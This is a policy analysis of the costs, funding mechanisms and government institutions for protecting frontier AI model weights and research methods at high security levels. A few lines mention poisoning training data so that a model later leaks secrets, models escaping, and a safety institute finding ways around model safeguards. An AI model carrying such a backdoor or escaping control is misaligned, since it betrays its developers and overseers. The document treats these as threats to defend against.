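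Gekker and colleagues want common minimum requirements for all developers, but also public help with the cost of measures that mainly protect the nation. Public help makes some sense at SL5, where the opponent is another state, because factories are not expected to pay for their own air defences. But unlike most factories, AI developers make something that an enemy could steal and use against everyone else, which is a reason for them to pay part of the cost. The fairest division is probably for companies to pay for known measures up to a compulsory standard, and for public money to pay for shared research and for services that only the state can provide.

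### Rewarding neglect and helping incumbents

A subsidy for fixing gaps in security gives the most to the companies that have neglected it. A developer that has already paid for a good system gets nothing, and one that expects help next year has a reason to delay its own spending. The government can limit these problems by paying only for work beyond the compulsory standard, and by funding shared research instead of reimbursing individual companies.

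Public help could also entrench the largest companies. If the government builds a secure data centre that only three developers are big enough to use, those three gain an advantage over everyone else. Mandates also favour big companies, which can absorb the cost of strict rules more easily than small ones. Published designs are better in this respect because they are most helpful to developers that could not afford to do the research themselves.

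The companies may not want the money on the government's terms. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* concludes that government involvement is probably necessary but risky, partly because officials may expect some control over the models in return.

### What strict security costs research

Strict security could slow research enough to cancel its benefits. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would take to protect a company's methods at each of the five levels. The first two levels hardly affect daily work, and the third brings noticeable restrictions. The top two would probably change how the whole organisation operates:

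- At level 4, staff may work remotely only from approved places, need permission for what they publish, face strict rules on foreign travel, and can't use AI coding assistants that run on outside servers.
- At level 5, nobody may work on protected methods remotely, travel is restricted, and some staff may have to live on site. Nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments, which is awkward because AI researchers often combine ideas from different areas.

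Protecting only the weights should be less disruptive, since most researchers never need the files. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed that strong security is expensive, and even those who worried about the cost didn't deny that it was needed. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption in particular companies.

Brundage thinks some traditional security measures would fail in AI and could destroy the American lead they are meant to protect. For example, requiring everyone at a frontier company to hold a security clearance would exclude many of the foreign researchers the American industry depends on.

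Safety research could suffer disproportionately, because much of it relies on the interactive coding that the draft SL5 standard would ban near the weights. Outside safety researchers would find it even harder to get access. A programme that slowed safety research more than capabilities research could leave the public worse off, even if it prevented a theft.

Nobody has measured these losses. In the invented example, society gains $2 billion a year after paying for the security, so lost research worth more than that would outweigh the benefit. People who think AI is advancing too quickly would count some of the delay as a gain, though presumably not the delay to safety work.

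Nevo answers that the tools and facilities should be ready early, but that developers should use them only when a model becomes important enough. The SL5 Task Force takes the same approach. He argues that having them ready doesn't slow anyone down. This is mostly right, and it is the best reply to the objection, but it postpones part of the problem. When strict security is needed, each company will still fear falling behind its rivals and will be tempted to wait a little longer. Developers or governments would need to agree in advance on what should trigger the stricter measures.

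### If open models catch up in months

If anyone can soon download a model as good as the protected one, security only delays access to its capabilities. On 29 May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many tests. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI was three months. Both estimates are much shorter than the gap of about a year that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave for 2025.

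The four-month figure is the time between an open model's release and the earlier release of the first closed model that was equally good. It doesn't predict when open models will match today's best closed model. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a little below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. The margins of error overlap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found a lag of 3.4 months for the open model GLM-5.2, but the best closed model was still well ahead, by 60 points to 51.

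Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, the true lag is closer to eight months.

The length of the lag makes a large difference to the invented example. Suppose that the $50 billion of harm would build up evenly over the year after a theft. If an equally good open model appears after four months, the theft itself accounts for only the first third of the harm, or about $16.7 billion. The yearly benefit of security falls from $3 billion to

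0.06 × $16.7 billion = $1 billion,

which is exactly what the security costs. With an eight-month lag, the benefit is $2 billion and the spending is still worthwhile. If the harm would have built up over three years instead, a four-month lag leaves a benefit of only about $0.3 billion.

This objection is serious and could be decisive for a model whose dangers would emerge slowly, but it is weaker where a few months matter a great deal. If a new model is very good at finding software flaws, four months gives defenders time to use it first and repair the flaws it finds. The lag is also measured from the closed model's release, so a thief who takes the weights during training gains the months of internal testing as well. The Cipher Brief considers unreleased models the most valuable targets for this reason. An intelligence service that could steal every new model would always have the latest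 one, rather than being several months behind with open models.

All of this assumes that someone keeps publishing strong models. Developers might stop if their models became dangerous enough, and the protection would then last longer.

### Distillation and leaked methods

A rival may not need the weights if it can train its own model on the original model's answers, which is called distillation, or learn how the developer built it. Brundage accepts that it is hard to defend against distillation without making the product less useful, but he thinks people overrate the technique. Even if the Chinese developer DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, which he hadn't seen anyone prove, R1 scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests.

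Stolen weights can also make distillation easier. A thief can ask the model unlimited questions without the developer noticing, even if the developer has never released it. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese companies could use stolen models this way to produce smaller, cheaper ones.

Leaked methods are harder to dismiss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal them, of which 38 came from RAND's earlier list for weights. The six new ones are mostly about people and what they can see or hear:

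- coaxing information out of staff
- learning from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets

The 20 experts who took part worried most about human sources, including employees who say too much at a conference or a party.

The overlap between the lists is still useful because some of the money would protect both weights and methods, through better passwords, prompt software updates and insider-threat programmes. It would not necessarily remove 38/44 of the risk, since one careless conversation may matter more than a dozen technical weaknesses. Securing the weights also helps keep methods secret, because the files reveal some of the techniques used to create them.

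If a training method leaks, the value of protecting model weights depends on who has the method. A criminal gang can't do much with a training method, but it could run a stolen model on rented hardware. A large state or a company like DeepSeek can use the method to train its own models, perhaps for several generations. Weight security therefore works well to keep dangerous models from spreading to weaker groups, but it only partially protects against a major rival.

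Even if a model's weights never leak, protecting them gives only a temporary advantage, because a rival with enough money will eventually be able to train a comparable model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to research cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, the computing to train a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two.

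Brundage concludes that companies should concentrate their strongest protection on weights, because keeping most methods secret would cost too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on how much to protect, but agree that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Public funding to protect weights makes sense for the same reason, as long as nobody expects it to preserve a national lead by itself.

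### Should anyone restrict weights?

Some defenders of open release doubt that keeping weights secret is a good aim. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, rejects the claim that open models will destroy investment at the frontier. It argues that companies will still have a reason to build the best models if those models remain far ahead and valuable. It treats the complaint about cheap Chinese models as a matter for trade law, which has established remedies for selling below cost but requires evidence of underpricing and injury.

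This is a good answer to anyone who wants public money mainly to protect American companies' profits, but it doesn't address misuse. *Public Safety*, part of the work on open weights by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, explains that people can retrain a published model on specialised chemical or biological data. Brundage wants very strong protection for some weights, but also thinks the public gains a lot from other models being open.

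Public money for security makes it cheaper to keep a model closed, so some developers may withhold models they would otherwise have published. People who think wide access does more good than harm could reasonably count that against the programme. But they also have reason to worry about theft by a foreign intelligence service, which would keep the model for itself and give the public none of the benefits of open release.

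## What would it cost, and how could governments pay?

Research on better defences would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a small pilot site one or two billion, and full facilities for training frontier models at SL5 tens of billions. The figure for full facilities comes from Sella Nevo, who gave no breakdown. The smaller figures are rough estimates based on the costs of ordinary data centres and research programmes. Governments could pay in many ways, from giving grants to owning the site outright. Their choice affects who controls the result and how much of the money replaces what companies would have spent anyway.

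### What Nevo's sprint would buy

The national programme that Nevo proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, his essay for IFP, would last two to three years. The White House would coordinate the defence, energy and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, although he thought each measure was worth taking even without the rest. His plan for facilities has three stages:

1. **A feasibility study.** Officials would find out whether existing buildings could be upgraded, what a new one would need, and who would have the legal authority to run it.
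2. **Small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them.** Engineers would test components and train staff there. The sites could also do sensitive work for the government, and take in a model that turned out after training to need much stronger protection.
3. **Full SL5 facilities.** The government would own them and partners would operate them, as at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo put the cost at "tens of billions".

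Two to three years looks too short for the full facilities, since Gekker and colleagues, with Nevo among the senior authors, later put SL5 at least five years away. The sprint's timetable is more realistic for the research and pilots.

Nevo didn't say whether his "tens of billions" includes the computing equipment, but it probably does, because he was describing the construction of whole facilities. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on the limits of national AI programmes, puts the capital cost of an ordinary one-gigawatt AI data centre at close to $40 billion. At that price, Nevo's figure would pay for roughly one large site, and most of the money would go on equipment that AI companies buy anyway. If the figure instead covers only the extra security, it could protect a large part of the industry.

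A government needs to know the extra cost of building to SL5 to decide how much public money to contribute, but no one seems to have published an estimate. On a $40 billion site, a 10 per cent premium would be $4 billion and a 50 per cent premium $20 billion.

A large site would also cost far more than training any one model inside it. *Sovereign by necessity* cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for training a frontier model in late 2027. The site would protect many models over its life, but the cost of replacing stolen weights still makes it hard to justify spending tens of billions on one. The main justification has to be the harm a theft could do to other people.

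A pilot may be possible fairly soon. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is already good enough for an SL5 site that runs finished models. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Mathematical proofs check the rules for passing information between the parts.

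This is much more optimistic than RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was impossible, but the new design suits a narrower range of uses. Its users would have limited outside connections, software that rarely changes and little physical access to the machines. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilots. It would be very awkward for running a public chatbot or a research laboratory. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so a government would have to pay for engineering before it could start construction.

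### Shielding, vetting and lost computing

Prices for shielded rooms, shielded racks and high-level staff vetting at the scale of an AI data centre are hard to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that closing the security gaps would take "substantial investments" in hardware, software, personnel and facilities, which is too vague to base a budget on.

The cost of the building depends partly on the threats it has to protect against. Thiergart and colleagues would apply only part of the US standard for secure intelligence facilities. The parts they would apply depend on whether the developer is guarding only against the theft of weights and keys, or also against sabotage, escaping models and the theft of research methods. A programme that dealt only with weight theft could probably avoid some of the expense.

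The cost also depends on when the work starts. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on 21 specialists in cyber and hardware security. It finds that including security features from the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding them to a finished data centre. Companies are building data centres at an unprecedented rate, so a government that waits a few years may face many that are expensive to upgrade.

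Vetting staff is probably a small part of the total cost. Suppose a developer has to clear 2,000 people at $20,000 each, a price invented for illustration. The first round would cost $40 million, and repeating it every 13 months, as the draft SL5 standard requires for the most sensitive jobs, would cost about $37 million a year. Even at five times the price, this would be small compared with the cost of a $40 billion site. The months that new researchers spend waiting for clearance could easily cost more than the checks themselves.

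Lost computing capacity could cost far more. If confidential computing slows models by 10 per cent, the low end of the range that Jain and colleagues cite, a $40 billion site loses capacity that cost about $4 billion. Research that halved the slowdown would save about $2 billion at that site, several times the cost of a substantial research programme.

Security rules can also add costs by delaying construction. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* uses a financial model to estimate that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 per cent of its total value. If the loss grows evenly with time, a three-month delay would cost about $125 million. Governments can avoid some of this cost by settling the security requirements before companies finish their designs.

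### Research budgets and company spending

Research programmes are cheaper, though none of the available examples closely matches the task. At the small end, George Mason University's *Designing deeper data center defense* (2026) describes a $100,000 project to protect the equipment that runs AI data centres, such as electrical and mechanical systems. The two researchers plan to produce a threat model, prototype defences, experimental results and at least one paper. One of them hopes to expand it into a project of about $1 million. The initial $100,000 is a reasonable price for a first study but is not enough to develop a tamper-proof AI chip.

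IFP has proposed a budget of at least $84 million a year for the whole of CAISI, the AI standards centre in the US Department of Commerce, which would pay for much more than weight security. During the Biden administration, Day One Project's *Advancing American AI through national public private partnerships for AI research* proposed ten research institutes, each jointly funded by government and industry at $10 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in total. The institutes were for general AI research, so the proposal mainly shows roughly what it would cost to fund many research groups for a decade.

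These costs look small next to what technology companies spend. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, citing figures compiled by the Financial Times. A hypothetical $30 billion security programme would equal about 4 per cent of that, or about 1.4 per cent a year if spread over three years. Some analysts expect the total to pass $1 trillion by 2027, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

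The comparison shows that the industry could probably afford the programme, but it doesn't show who should pay. The $725 billion also covers much besides frontier AI. In a public budget, $30 billion is a very large sum, enough to fund CAISI at IFP's proposed level for more than 350 years.

| Figure | What it covers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | The George Mason University project | A real project, but only a first study |
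| $84 million a year | IFP's proposed minimum for CAISI | A proposal, mostly for other work |
| $1 billion over ten years | Day One Project's ten institutes | An older proposal, and not about security |
| Over $500 million | Opening a 100-megawatt data centre a year late | An estimate for an illustrative site |
| Nearly $40 billion | An ordinary one-gigawatt AI data centre | A rounded estimate, without SL5 security |
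| "Tens of billions" | Nevo's full SL5 facilities | One specialist's order of magnitude |
| $725 billion | Four companies' capital spending in 2026 | Company plans, which can change during the year |

### Permission to spend, and the money itself

A new American programme normally needs two decisions from Congress. Authorisation creates the programme or permits an agency to run it, and often caps spending. Appropriation provides the money. Different committees write the two kinds of law, and Congress often appropriates less than it has authorised, or nothing.

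Suppose that Congress authorises $600 million over three years for research on weight security but appropriates only $50 million for the first year. The agency can sign contracts worth only $50 million that year, because the authorisation just limits how much Congress might provide.

A law can also require security measures without funding them. Gekker and colleagues mention Section 1627 of the Senate's defence authorisation bill for 2026, which dealt with security requirements for AI companies that contract with the Pentagon. A provision of that kind can oblige a contractor to protect its systems and still leave open who pays for the work.

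If Congress hasn't agreed on new appropriations when the fiscal year begins on 1 October, it usually extends the old ones for a few weeks or months. Agencies generally can't start new programmes during an extension, so research planned for October might not begin until spring.

An agency can often fund a research grant from its existing budget if the work fits its purpose. A government-owned data centre needs explicit approval and many years of funding, and a Congress that pays for the foundations can't force a later one to buy the chips. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend multi-year funding with support from both parties. Congress could make the money available for several years, or appropriate the full cost of a site before construction starts. Appropriating the full cost is safer for the project but harder to pass, because the whole cost appears at once.

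### Who pays and who owns the result

Each form of payment divides the cost and the ownership differently. Contracts vary, so the table gives the usual arrangement in the United States.

| Form of payment | Who pays | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants and contracts | The government | Usually the university or company, with a licence for the government |
| Technology transfer | The government paid for the original; the manufacturer pays to adapt it, perhaps with a subsidy | The government keeps the original; the manufacturer owns its product |
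| Small-business awards | The government | The small business, with a licence for the government |
| Shared-cost projects | Government and companies, in agreed shares | Whoever the agreement names |
| Tax credits | The company, which later pays less tax | The company |
| Purchases conditional on security | The government, as a customer | The company owns the system; the government gets a service |
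| Prizes | Competitors pay for their own work; the government pays the winner | Usually the winner |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated sites | The government, which may charge users | The government owns the site; developers would normally keep their weights |
| Help in kind | The agencies that provide staff, land or equipment | The agencies keep their property; the developer owns what it builds with the help |

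### Paying for new knowledge

Research grants and contracts suit problems nobody knows how to solve, such as detecting poisoned training data or preventing a chip's emissions from leaking secret information. IAPS suggests that the defence research agency DARPA appoint two new programme managers, one for AI hardware security and one for the security of physical supply chains. A DARPA manager typically sets a difficult target, pays several teams to pursue it and stops funding those that fall behind, which works well when it is unclear which approach will succeed.

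Much of the expertise is in universities, start-ups and AI companies, according to FAS, an American science policy group. It wants federal research funding to move faster and to bring in companies that can share computing and frontier models. Access may be a bigger obstacle than money. IAPS notes that independent researchers struggle to study how well AI chips resist emission attacks, because manufacturers keep the designs secret. A university might use its grant to develop a defence for a chip that is not on the market. A contract that includes a chipmaker from the start is more likely to lead to a product, but the chipmaker may want to keep the results to itself.

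Technology transfer suits the anti-tamper devices and emission controls that the government has already paid to develop. But the agency that owns the technology may refuse to release it, or may take so long that the next generation of chips is finished first.

Nevo proposes funding some of the work to adapt it through SBIR and STTR, the main federal research programmes for small businesses. These awards suit work on a single component, such as a tamper sensor or a device that caps outgoing data. A small firm can't redesign Nvidia's chips, and it may not survive if only five companies in the world want its product.

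Prizes, which IAPS also suggests, are best for goals that a judge can test cheaply. A government could hide a set of weights in a protected chip and offer $5 million to anyone who extracts them. It would pay only if someone succeeded, and engineers would learn about a weakness before an enemy used it. Prizes work poorly for expensive hardware because competitors have to fund their work before they know whether they will win. An unclaimed prize is also weak evidence of security, because an intelligence service that knew how to break the chip would have no reason to enter.

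### Sharing the bill with companies

Shared-cost projects suit work that has both commercial and public value, such as security features in the next generation of chips. They can also keep a company interested, because it loses its own money if the project fails. The government can use an other transaction agreement, a contract outside most of the usual purchasing rules, which lets the two sides negotiate who owns the inventions.

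*U.S. Government–Industry Partnerships for Advanced AI*, a RAND study by Kotila and colleagues, examines how such partnerships work. According to Gekker and colleagues, who summarised it before publication, the features that apply to AI security include:

- shared goals, with each side contributing what the other lacks
- shared cost and risk
- flexible agreements, often lasting more than twenty years
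- protection for companies' intellectual property and relief from some regulation
- joint decisions about how to run the partnership

The long contracts are poorly suited to AI chips. A company may reasonably agree to use a building and its power supply for twenty years, but it will want to replace the chips several times in that period. A partnership could combine a long contract for the site with shorter ones for the computing. Otherwise the government might be guarding obsolete equipment while developers train their best models elsewhere.

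Shared-cost projects often fail in a less obvious way, when a company counts work it would have done anyway as its contribution. If a developer values its engineers' time at $50 million but had already planned $40 million of that work, it has added only $10 million. The largest partner may also write the requirements to suit its own systems. Gekker and colleagues suggest independent audits, perhaps through a joint board, and clear rules about who decides what. An agency could help by setting each side's contribution in advance and requiring companies to share the designs.

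Tax credits are simpler to run and, once enacted, need no yearly appropriation. They suit known measures with clear invoices, such as shielding or secure racks. But they reward spending that would have happened anyway. Suppose companies already plan $3 billion of security spending and a 25 per cent credit persuades them to spend $4 billion. The Treasury would lose $1 billion in tax revenue, as much as the entire increase in security spending. Companies would also have a reason to claim ordinary construction as security spending. A company that owes no tax may get no immediate benefit.

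Tax relief may have little influence on the largest investment decisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the time needed to get power mattered more to data-centre investors than energy costs or tax incentives. A government could therefore reward secure designs with faster permits and grid connections, although other users might then have to wait longer for power. Carnegie's estimate implies that opening a secure 100-megawatt site a year earlier would be worth more than $500 million, which could be enough to interest companies that would ignore a modest tax credit.

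Governments can also encourage security by promising to buy AI services only from systems that reach a verified security level, and perhaps by paying more for them. This suits defences that companies already know how to build. Mitch and colleagues studied four approaches for RAND, one of which would authorise developers for federal use. Inspectors would need something to test against. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guideline on AI data centre security in July 2026 that might be a starting point, but a guideline needs clear tests before anyone can certify a company against it.

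Government purchases may be too small to change how a developer works. Nevo cites a figure of $4.6 billion for AI-related federal contracts in August 2023. This has probably grown, but it was less than 1 per cent of what the four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. A developer might respond by building a separate, well-guarded system for the government while leaving the same weights on a weaker one for everyone else, where a thief would go instead. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover every copy of the weights, including those researchers use, and a developer might then decide that the government's business wasn't worth the effort.

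### Public sites and help in kind

A government-owned, contractor-operated site suits the complete SL5 system, in which buildings, networks, guards and staff checks have to work together. Gekker and colleagues see the Department of Energy as a natural starting point because its facilities already protect nuclear materials and classified information. The government could require strict security from the start and let several developers share the site, so that none had to build its own.

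The hardest part would be persuading developers to use the site. They might fear official control over their models, slower research, or sharing a building with competitors. If only one developer came, the public would have paid for a single company's data centre. The chips would also lose value quickly. If $25 billion of a $40 billion site were chips that lasted five years, replacing them would cost $5 billion a year, so the government would need either rent from the developers or a large yearly appropriation. A binding agreement with developers before construction would reduce the risk of having too few tenants.

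A government can also help in kind, by providing land, power, staff vetting, threat intelligence or specialists to test the defences. This is often the best way to provide things that companies can't buy. *Beyond corporate promises*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the National Security Agency and CAISI start exploring how agencies could help.

Land and power are less secret and may be easier for governments to offer. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared 17 Department of Energy sites, two private data centres and three retired plants. Most had moderate potential, and Pantex in Texas, the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri and the private Stargate site in Texas ranked among the highest. Reusing a guarded site might save time, but the building would still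 need to meet SL5 rules, and existing work at the site would need protection from the new occupants.

Help in kind looks cheap because much of its cost is hidden in other budgets. An agency that lends 50 specialists to AI companies has 50 fewer for its other work, and it may recall them in a crisis, when the companies need them most. A separate appropriation for the staff would make the cost visible and the help more reliable. Companies should also know in advance who qualifies for help, or the agency may favor whichever developer has the best contacts.

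### Three illustrative budgets

The budgets below are illustrations, not official estimates. They include Nevo's three stages, and each larger budget contains the smaller ones. Facility costs are based on $40 billion per gigawatt, or $40 million per megawatt.

The research budget is $600 million over three years. It might divide as follows:

- $240 million for chip security, including confidential computing and tamper protection
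- $120 million for verified versions of small, important programs, such as those that release keys or cap outgoing data
- $120 million for testbeds and specialists who attack the defences
- $75 million for detecting poisoned data and altered components
- $30 million for prizes and small-business awards
- $15 million for the feasibility study and work on standards

The next size up adds a 20-megawatt pilot that runs models but does not train them. It would have about 10,000 chips if each chip and its share of the cooling used two kilowatts. At the usual price, the site would cost $800 million. This estimate assumes that SL5 security would raise that by half, to $1.2 billion, because small and unfamiliar projects tend to be expensive. Staff, vetting and attack tests in the first few years would cost another $200 million. With the research, the total is $2 billion.

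The largest budget is $30 billion. After the research and the pilot, $28 billion remains. If security adds 25 per cent to the price of a large site, this buys

$28 billion ÷ ($40 billion per gigawatt × 1.25) = 0.56 gigawatts.

That is a little over half of the one-gigawatt site in the earlier comparison.

| Budget | What it buys | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million: research only | Published designs, tested components, better evidence about costs, and a decision on whether a full site is practical | No secure building; no proof that the parts work together; companies still have to adopt the results |
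| $2 billion: research and a pilot | A working site for government use and emergencies, and a realistic target for attack tests | Weights remain exposed during training and wherever other copies exist; most researchers and customers can't use the site |
| $30 billion: full facilities | About 560 megawatts for training, studying and running the most sensitive models | Too little room for every developer; no secure service for the general public; running costs and new chips; distillation and leaked methods |

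Developers could pay part of the $30 billion. The 560-megawatt site would cost $22.4 billion without the extra security, and if developers paid that because they needed the computing anyway, the public would pay the remaining $7.6 billion. If the security premium turned out to be 50 per cent instead of 25, security for a site of the same size would cost $11.2 billion instead of $5.6 billion, and the public share would rise to $13.2 billion. Finding the real premium is therefore one of the most valuable things a pilot could do.

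The earlier invented example, in which a theft costs society $50 billion, gives a rough idea of how effective each programme must be to break even. Spending $600 million over ten years, or $60 million a year, breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by 0.12 percentage points. Over the same period, the $2 billion programme needs a cut of 0.4 points, and $7.6 billion of extra security needs about 1.5. These figures leave out interest, running costs and lost research time. The research budget needs only a small cut in risk to break even, but it can achieve that only if developers use the results.

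A government could start with the research and the feasibility study, and pay for the large site only after the pilot had survived attacks by the government's own intelligence specialists. This would limit the money wasted if the design failed, though it would probably delay the large site into the 2030s. Reserving land and a power connection during the pilot, and asking chipmakers early for the security features the large site would need, could shorten the delay without committing the government to the full $30 billion.

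## Which institutions could do the work?

No single institution could do all of this work, so the US government would probably have to divide it among three. The National Security Agency (NSA) knows the most about how states steal secrets, the Department of Energy has guarded sites, and CAISI, the AI standards centre in the Department of Commerce, works most closely with the developers. The government should keep the people who protect a company's weights apart from those who want to use its models, because trust can fail quickly when the government is also a customer, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows.

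A suitable institution needs legal authority for its part of the work, enough technical skill, and access to secret intelligence about attackers. It also has to be able to pay for the work or host the companies. The companies have to trust it, because most of this help is voluntary. For example, an agency can't test a developer's network without the developer's permission.

### Spies, investigators and network defenders

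The NSA intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers, and it also protects the US government's own secret networks. This work gives it first-hand knowledge of state attacks that commercial testers lack. Its AI Security Center, which opened in 2023, works with companies on protecting AI systems. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the centre give developers unclassified warnings, which people without clearances could read, about how foreign services target their staff. The NSA has no general power to inspect a private company, so it can test the defences only of developers that invite it.

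CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security, advises companies on protecting their networks and can rarely compel them to act. Developers may find it less alarming than an intelligence agency. It also runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which government and industry exchange warnings. But CISA has to serve the whole economy, and defending a few files of model weights against a leading state is unusually specialised work.

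The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets people and buildings for classified work. A company normally needs a government sponsor and a genuine need for classified information before the DCSA will clear its premises. This doesn't suit a developer that wants to vet a researcher who works only on commercial models. Gekker and colleagues propose either extending full clearances to these researchers or running selected checks, such as one for ties to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. Full clearances would also let some staff read classified warnings.

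Either approach may need new law. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that American companies can't discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it. Nevo's essay for IFP cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for exceptions to employment law. Private nuclear plants already have to vet workers before letting them into sensitive areas unescorted.

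### CAISI and the research funders

CAISI has the best working relationship with the developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the new agreements allow testing in classified environments. Developers already trust CAISI with sensitive models. They often give it versions with weaker safety guardrails, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

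Most of this work tests what a model can do, not whether a spy could steal it. The agreements also cover research to "advance the state of AI security", according to the announcement quoted in Business Today's *Microsoft, Google, and xAI to give early access of next-gen AI models* (2026), so CAISI could probably build on them to expand into weight protection. Its main weakness is its size. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's CSET told CNN that it has far fewer staff and far less computing power than the big technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

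DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is the obvious funder for difficult engineering research. Nevo proposes that it lead the work on rewriting insecure software and on formal verification, and share chip security with the National Science Foundation (NSF). DARPA can run both open and classified projects. Its programme managers usually stay only a few years, though, so another agency or a company has to maintain what its projects produce.

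The NSF mainly funds universities, whose researchers want to publish their work. It could fund research on detecting poisoned data, or on how much a model's answers reveal about its weights. It is a poor choice for developing a tamper-resistant device, because publishing the exact design would help an attacker.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, several of which work on nuclear weapons. Those sites already have armed guards, secure computing and staff with clearances. The department grants its own clearances and has its own counterintelligence office, so it could combine people and powers that are otherwise spread across the government. Contractors run nearly all of its laboratories, so the department has long experience with the ownership arrangement Nevo proposes for a full SL5 site.

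The department has much less experience of hosting commercial competitors. Gekker and colleagues note that its early AI partnerships have concentrated on scientific research. An AI company might want to replace thousands of chips or bring in a new team at short notice, and a weapons laboratory has good reasons to refuse. The laboratories also want powerful models for their own research, so the department could become a customer of the companies it hosts.

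### Research centres with government sponsors

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is an independent body that works for a government agency under a long-term agreement. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories are FFRDCs. An agency can share secret or commercially sensitive information with its FFRDC more freely than with an ordinary contractor. In return, the centre must avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private companies for government work.

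These rules are useful for security testing. A developer may worry that a commercial tester studying its network also works for a rival or will recommend its own products. An FFRDC has less to gain from doing either.

MITRE, a non-profit company, runs several of these centres, including one on cybersecurity for NIST, the agency that contains CAISI. MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of hackers' techniques, and ATLAS, a similar one for attacks on AI. CAISI could probably get specialists through MITRE faster than it could hire them. Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the Pentagon, builds and tests prototypes, so it would be better suited to hardware, such as tamper protection for an AI chip.

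An FFRDC still depends on its sponsor for money and tasks, so a developer that distrusts the Pentagon may not trust Lincoln Laboratory either. These centres also don't hand out large grants or mass-produce chips, so someone else would have to turn a successful prototype into a product.

### Bodies outside government

RAND, which runs federally funded research and development centers, and the SL5 Task Force can bring developers and government specialists together to write standards. They have no power to enforce those standards, which is probably part of their appeal to companies, because a company can discuss a weakness with them without talking to a regulator.

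The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has its members' trust but a more limited role. Gekker and colleagues find gaps in its membership, its depth on security and its routine sharing of operational information. They propose an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, like those in finance and energy. If one developer discovered a backdoor in a supplier's software, the centre could remove the developer's confidential details and warn the others the same day.

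Such a centre would need rules to protect members from antitrust claims and from lawsuits over what they report in good faith. It would also need excellent security, because a database of every developer's weaknesses would be a valuable target. Membership fees could cover much of the cost, so public money might be needed only to start it.

### Britain's equivalents

Britain has close equivalents of several American bodies. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and Microsoft has signed similar agreements with it and with CAISI. In December 2025 the institute reported weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). This is good evidence that the institute can find ways around a model's safeguards, but not that it can prevent theft of the weights.

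The National Cyber Security Centre has more of the relevant skills. It is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, so it has the NSA's kind of knowledge about attackers and a similar conflict of interest. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research much as DARPA does, but it sits outside the defence ministry. ARIA could pay for work on verified software or safer chips that developers anywhere could use.

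None of them has much authority over the leading American developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company. British public money would therefore achieve the most if spent on research and testing, unless developers start keeping important weights in British data centres.

### How the candidates compare

The ratings below are rough judgements. The trust ratings are the least certain, because companies rarely say publicly what they think of the agencies they deal with.

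| Institution | Legal authority | Technical skill | Secret intelligence | Paying or hosting | Companies' trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and its AI Security Center | Can advise and warn; needs consent to test | Excellent on state attacks | Excellent | Can lend specialists | Mixed |
| DARPA | Can fund research; sets no rules | Strong, through the teams it pays | Good | Pays but doesn't host | Fairly good, but part of the Pentagon |
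| NSF | Can fund research; sets no rules | Strong in universities | Little | Pays but doesn't host | Good |
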